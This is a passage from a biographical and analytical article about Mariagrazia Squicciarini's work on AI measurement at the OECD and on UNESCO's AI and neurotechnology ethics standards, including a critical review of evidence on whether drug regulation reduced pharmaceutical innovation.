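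*A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity* (2024), the successor to the 2018 ranking of digital sectors, scores sectors on AI skills, AI innovation, AI use and exposure to AI. IT services score high on all four, while pharmaceuticals have many workers with AI skills but little AI innovation.

### Labour-saving technologies and employment

In *Labour-saving technologies and employment levels* (2022), Squicciarini and Jacopo Staccioli asked whether robots were making workers redundant. They used text analysis to find robotics patents at the European Patent Office that explicitly aimed to save labour, then linked the inventions to the occupations most exposed to them. They found no appreciable negative effect on these occupations' shares of employment in OECD countries over the previous decade.

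They presented the employment result as preliminary. A patent shows that an inventor hoped to save labour, but not that any firm installed the machine. Occupations also grow and shrink for other reasons, such as trade and an ageing population, so a stable share could hide some job losses. The total number of jobs could also fall while the share stays stable.

Recent evidence on AI and employment is mixed. In a draft resolution on AI and work, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE, 2026) cited OECD findings that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI, but young workers may be faring worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring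 of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found no discernible fall in total headcount.

These results do not contradict the 2022 paper. Robots mostly do physical work, while language models produce text and code, so they affect different occupations. A fall in entry-level hiring could also take years to appear in the employment shares that Squicciarini and Staccioli used.

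## Work and public arguments at UNESCO

At UNESCO, Squicciarini moved from measuring AI to promoting standards for it. Much of her work there concerned the Recommendation.

### The Recommendation and its two tools

UNESCO's General Conference asked for a standard on AI ethics in November 2019, and 193 member states adopted it by acclamation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has no single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It covers AI systems from research to dismantling. It is based on four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusion; and peaceful and just societies. It also has ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and describes what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data,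 health, gender and labour. Member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis" and can choose to do so through new laws.

UNESCO built two tools to help them and launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) examines a country, and might record whether it has a data protection law and how many of its people are online. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines a particular AI system. If a welfare office used one to screen claims, for example, the assessment might look at who could lose out.

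For the RAM, UNESCO's staff turned the themes of the Recommendation into numerical and descriptive indicators, with guidance from a group of experts. The indicators cover law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* also sets out how the organisation and the country divide the work. Member states had asked for such a tool because, UNESCO explained at the launch, they are at different stages of AI development and their governments differ widely in capacity. According to GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education, both tools aim to check that a country's laws and institutions can cope with AI and that AI systems match the Recommendation's values.

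Squicciarini was still at the OECD when the drafting began, and her known work concerns the use of the Recommendation rather than its wording.

### Her slides, the G7 toolkit and India

In her slides of May 2022, Squicciarini presented figures on patents, hiring and investment, then turned to the "downsides of self-regulation" and the lack of a global standard. She then presented the Recommendation as the remedy. A later slide on education used her 2021 study with Samek and Cammeraat. It charted the 30 skills most common in American AI jobs from 2017 to 2019 and noted that many were fairly general or were software tools such as MATLAB and R.

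The slide on patents names no source, and its figures support only part of the case. If American and Chinese groups own most AI patents, other countries will mostly use systems designed abroad, which is a reason to want common rules. Patent ownership is not evidence that self-regulation has failed, and the slides contain no figures on that.

Squicciarini may not have devised the sequence herself. In March 2023 the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who had chaired the expert group that drafted the Recommendation, gave a talk that opened with nearly the same slides in the same order. UNESCO probably had a standard presentation that several speakers adapted.

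In October 2024 Squicciarini spoke for UNESCO on the G7 toolkit, a guide to help governments assess the risks of using AI in the public sector. She said in UNESCO's *Paving the Way for Responsible AI* (2024) that biased algorithms cause real rather than virtual harm, as people discover when a system decides whether they receive support. The release presents her as a spokesperson and does not credit her with writing any of the toolkit. She was her sector's contact for the G7, so she may well have worked on it.

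Her part in India's readiness assessment is also unclear. Das (2025) interviewed her in May 2025 for *UNESCO's Ethical AI Blueprint* about the consultation, which UNESCO's South Asia office ran with India's IT ministry and the law firm Ikigai Law. Participants discussed governance, the workforce, infrastructure and uses of AI. She welcomed India's leadership on AI ethics, but the article does not describe her role.

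The finished assessment came out in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the work, as CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported.

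### The neurotechnology report

Squicciarini co-wrote *Unveiling the Neurotechnology Landscape* (Hain, Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2023) with two researchers from Aalborg University in Denmark and her UNESCO colleague Lihui Xu. The paper maps who develops neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that read, alter or imitate the nervous system. It continues her OECD work on AI but uses language models instead of hand-built keyword lists.

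The method starts from science and works towards inventions:

1. The authors found about 1.05 million English-language neuroscience papers from 2000 to 2021 in the Scopus database. They kept the 2,000 most cited from each year.
2. A language model trained on scientific text converted each abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted the papers into 218 topics.
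3. A second model extracted technical terms from the papers. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, labelled the topics and scored their relevance. It linked 109 to neurotechnology, and a neuroscientist helped to check the topics.
4. The authors turned the top 100 terms for each topic into a search query and looked for patents with a similar meaning, even if the wording differed. They covered the years 2000 to 2020, applied the same two-office rule as the 2020 AI paper, and left out patents classed only as pharmaceuticals.

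Research and patenting were both concentrated in a few countries, though not always the same ones.

| Country | Share of most-cited papers, 2000–2021 | Share of patents, 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | outside the top six |
| Germany | 7% | 7% |
| China | 5% | 10% |
| Japan | 4% | 7% |
| France | 4% | 5% |
| South Korea | outside the top ten | 11% |

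Ten countries produced more than 80% of the most-cited papers, while 70% of countries had fewer than ten papers each. Six countries accounted for 87% of the patents. Britain's results suggest that strong science does not automatically lead to patents.

The growth figures in the report's summary, a 35-fold rise in publications and a 20-fold rise in patents, are misleading because they compare running totals. If researchers had published the same number of papers every year from 2000 to 2021, the total would still have grown 22-fold. The yearly figures are more useful. Neuroscience papers rose from about 35,000 in 2000 to more than 90,000 in 2021, and yearly patent applications doubled between 2015 and 2020.

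The set of patents is also open to question. IBM led with 126, followed by the Chinese insurer Ping An with 105 and Fujitsu with 78. Computer technology was the largest field, ahead of medical technology. This is partly because the report's definition includes technology that imitates the brain, such as neuromorphic chips. But the neuroscience papers came partly from journals on artificial neural networks, and the authors told GPT-4 to be "very permissive" when judging relevance. Some of the patents may therefore be ordinary AI software with little connection to brains.

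The investment figures come from a market research firm, NeuroTech Analytics. Annual private funding for neurotechnology companies rose from $331 million in 2010 to $7.3 billion in 2020, a 22-fold increase. The often-quoted $33.2 billion is the total invested by 2020. Medical Xpress' *AI-supercharged neurotech threatens mental privacy* (2023), an AFP story, confused the two by reporting that investment had risen to $33.2 billion. Hain and colleagues separately estimated, from a handful of national programmes, that governments had committed more than $6 billion since 2013.

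### From the report to a standard

Squicciarini presented the work at a UNESCO conference in Paris in July 2023. AI lets researchers process brain data in ways that were impossible before. "It's like putting neurotech on steroids," she told AFP. She added that UNESCO did not consider neurotechnology a bad thing. "If anything it's fantastic," Medical Xpress quoted her as saying, and she gave the examples of blind people seeing again and paralysed people walking.

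Her report gives examples of both benefits and dangers. In May 2023 researchers announced that a wireless link between brain and spine had helped people with spinal cord injuries to walk. Headsets that record the brain's electrical activity already cost only a few hundred dollars. In one hypothetical case, a game company sells players' recordings to a health insurer, which finds signs of anxiety and raises their premiums. The report also describes how electrodes implanted to treat compulsive behaviour can change a patient's personality or memories.

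Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether such risks call for new "neurorights". Supporters want explicit legal protection for the brain and its data. Opponents say that existing human rights already cover privacy and freedom of thought, and that adding more could weaken them. Hain and colleagues did not take a side, but argued that a common ethical framework was urgently needed, especially outside medicine, where few countries had any rules.

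UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and other information that could reveal a person's mental state, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026). The 2023 report was one of several studies UNESCO produced before the negotiations, so it may have informed them, but its influence on the final text is hard to trace. The secretary general of the German Commission for UNESCO pointed out that the standard still depends on governments to put it into national policy.

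### Her public case for ethical AI

Squicciarini has made much the same case in interviews and on panels, arguing mainly that ethics belongs in the design of an AI system from the start. "AI ethics must not be an afterthought," she told Das. She uses "ethical AI" to mean technology that respects human rights, human dignity and fundamental freedoms throughout its life. Participants at a roundtable she chaired in 2025 contrasted this with "responsible" AI, which they took to be more about technical qualities, according to Bremmers-Carrasco (2025), a doctoral student who wrote about the event.

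A definition based on human rights has a practical advantage because most governments have already signed human rights treaties. But it does not settle cases in which rights conflict, such as when a police system might prevent violence but requires mass surveillance. At the New Delhi panel in February 2026, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, doubted that people would ever agree on a single set of ethical values. Squicciarini replied later in the discussion that even if people cannot agree on what technology should do, they can agree on what they do not want it to do.

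The European Union has tried this approach. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament on the same panel, gave examples of uses that the EU's AI Act bans, including predictive policing and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Squicciarini also argued that ethical systems are better products. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce told the panel that a voice assistant has to understand many accents, including those of deaf speakers, and that the most inclusive design would sell best. Squicciarini used this example to answer people who consider inclusion costly. In this case ethics and profit favor the same design, but rules matter most when they conflict, as with a profitable product that collects more personal data than its users would want.

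On work, she advised young people to prepare rather than worry. She told Das that with a computer and the right training, they can already build solutions to problems in their own communities, and that economic activity follows once a need has been met. "It's a matter of access and skills, not fear," she said, adding that coding alone is not enough and that young people also need digital literacy, persistence and social skills. Her studies of job advertisements support the last point but offer less support for her optimism, since most of the AI jobs advertised were for specialists. Training may help a young person compete for a job without creating more entry-level jobs.

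### Did regulation hold back the drug industry?

In New Delhi, Squicciarini supported her case by comparing AI to medicines. She said pharmaceuticals are among the most heavily regulated products, yet "I have never seen one single study" proving that regulation had reduced the industry's innovation, productivity or earnings, though she allowed that this might be her own ignorance. According to the Digital Watch transcript, she said the same reasoning should apply to AI because it is becoming as much a part of daily life as paracetamol. Bremmers-Carrasco had made the same comparison in her account of the 2025 roundtable, adding that drug regulation created public trust.

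Economists have studied regulation's effect on innovation for more than fifty years, and several have found that regulation reduced it. The best-known case is the 1962 amendments to American drug law. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also stopped letting drugs onto the market automatically when the Food and Drug Administration raised no objection in time.

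Sam Peltzman examined the results of the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs depended on factors such as market size, then predicted that about 41 a year would have appeared without the amendments. The actual average was about 16. He found little sign that the amendments had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and estimated that their net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

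His method is weak because it attributes the whole gap to the law, when other things changed at about the same time. Thalidomide made companies and doctors more cautious, and the run of discoveries that followed the first antibiotics may have been coming to an end. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a cure. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published a critical comment in 1975, and Peltzman defended his work in the same journal. His estimate of the cost to consumers is the most doubtful part, because he infers a drug's value from how much doctors prescribe it, and doctors can be slow to notice that a drug does not work.

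Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) partly addressed the problem by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. A large part of the American decline therefore probably had causes common to both countries. The rest is still substantial, and Grabowski and his colleagues concluded that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

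Wiggins (1981) later found fewer new drugs in the types of medicine with longer approval delays. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found that companies invest less in cancer treatments that need longer trials, partly because the patent runs down during the trial. Trial length depends on the disease as well as the regulator, but the result shows how demands for more evidence can discourage research.

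Some evidence also supports Squicciarini, especially about earnings. Thomas (1990) found that American regulation badly hurt research at small drug companies, while large ones lost little and gained sales from weaker competition. In a 1994 study, he argued that strict standards had helped British companies by pushing out weak products and leaving firms that could compete worldwide. Katz (2007) argued that buyers cannot judge a drug for themselves, so without credible testing, bad drugs could drive out good ones.

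Squicciarini's claim is therefore wrong as she stated it, unless "proving" requires a degree of certainty that studies of past laws can rarely reach. The research supports the narrower claim that a strictly regulated industry can remain inventive and profitable. It does not settle whether the amendments did more good than harm, since avoiding another thalidomide disaster may justify having fewer new drugs.

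Drug regulators can keep a product off the market, and that power creates both the delays and the public trust. The Recommendation has no approval stage, so the history of drug regulation is less relevant to it than to binding laws such as the EU's AI Act.

Her colleague Tawfik Jelassi, who spoke next, saw a conflict between innovation and regulation, but not between innovation and ethics. He said that creative people need freedom and that he did not want rules that hindered innovation. Benifei stressed the harm of waiting, arguing that governments left social media largely unregulated and that some of the consequences can no longer be undone.

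### Can a voluntary standard work?

The strongest objection to the Recommendation is that governments can vote for it, win credit for doing so and change nothing, and no court or penalty would stop them. This resembles Squicciarini's own objection to self-regulation. If companies cannot be trusted to police themselves, it is not obvious why governments can. Ruttkamp-Bloem called similar behaviour under self-regulation "ethics blue-washing".

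The standard is also weakest in the United States, where AI development is most concentrated. The country was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

*Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) reports that 75% of organisations have policies on the use of AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. These are internal policies, so they offer only an indirect comparison with government commitments.

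UNESCO says it cannot impose rules but can help countries write their own. Squicciarini told Das that the organisation wanted a two-way dialogue with governments, to learn what worked and where they needed support. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation also set up a scheme, also voluntary, for companies to disclose how far they follow the Recommendation. In September 2026 UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, said that countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies and institutions, according to Qatar News Agency's *Ahead of Forum Kickoff, UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global* (2026). A week later, his deputy, Åsa Regnér, was less optimistic at the opening of UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh, saying that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens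 in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

The number of countries taking part has grown. In 2023 UNESCO was helping more than 40 countries apply the Recommendation, and in October 2024 it referred to readiness and impact assessments in 60. The later figure combines the two tools, so the number of completed country assessments may be lower. It also measures activity rather than results. A better measure would be how many governments changed a law or refused to buy a harmful system because of an assessment.
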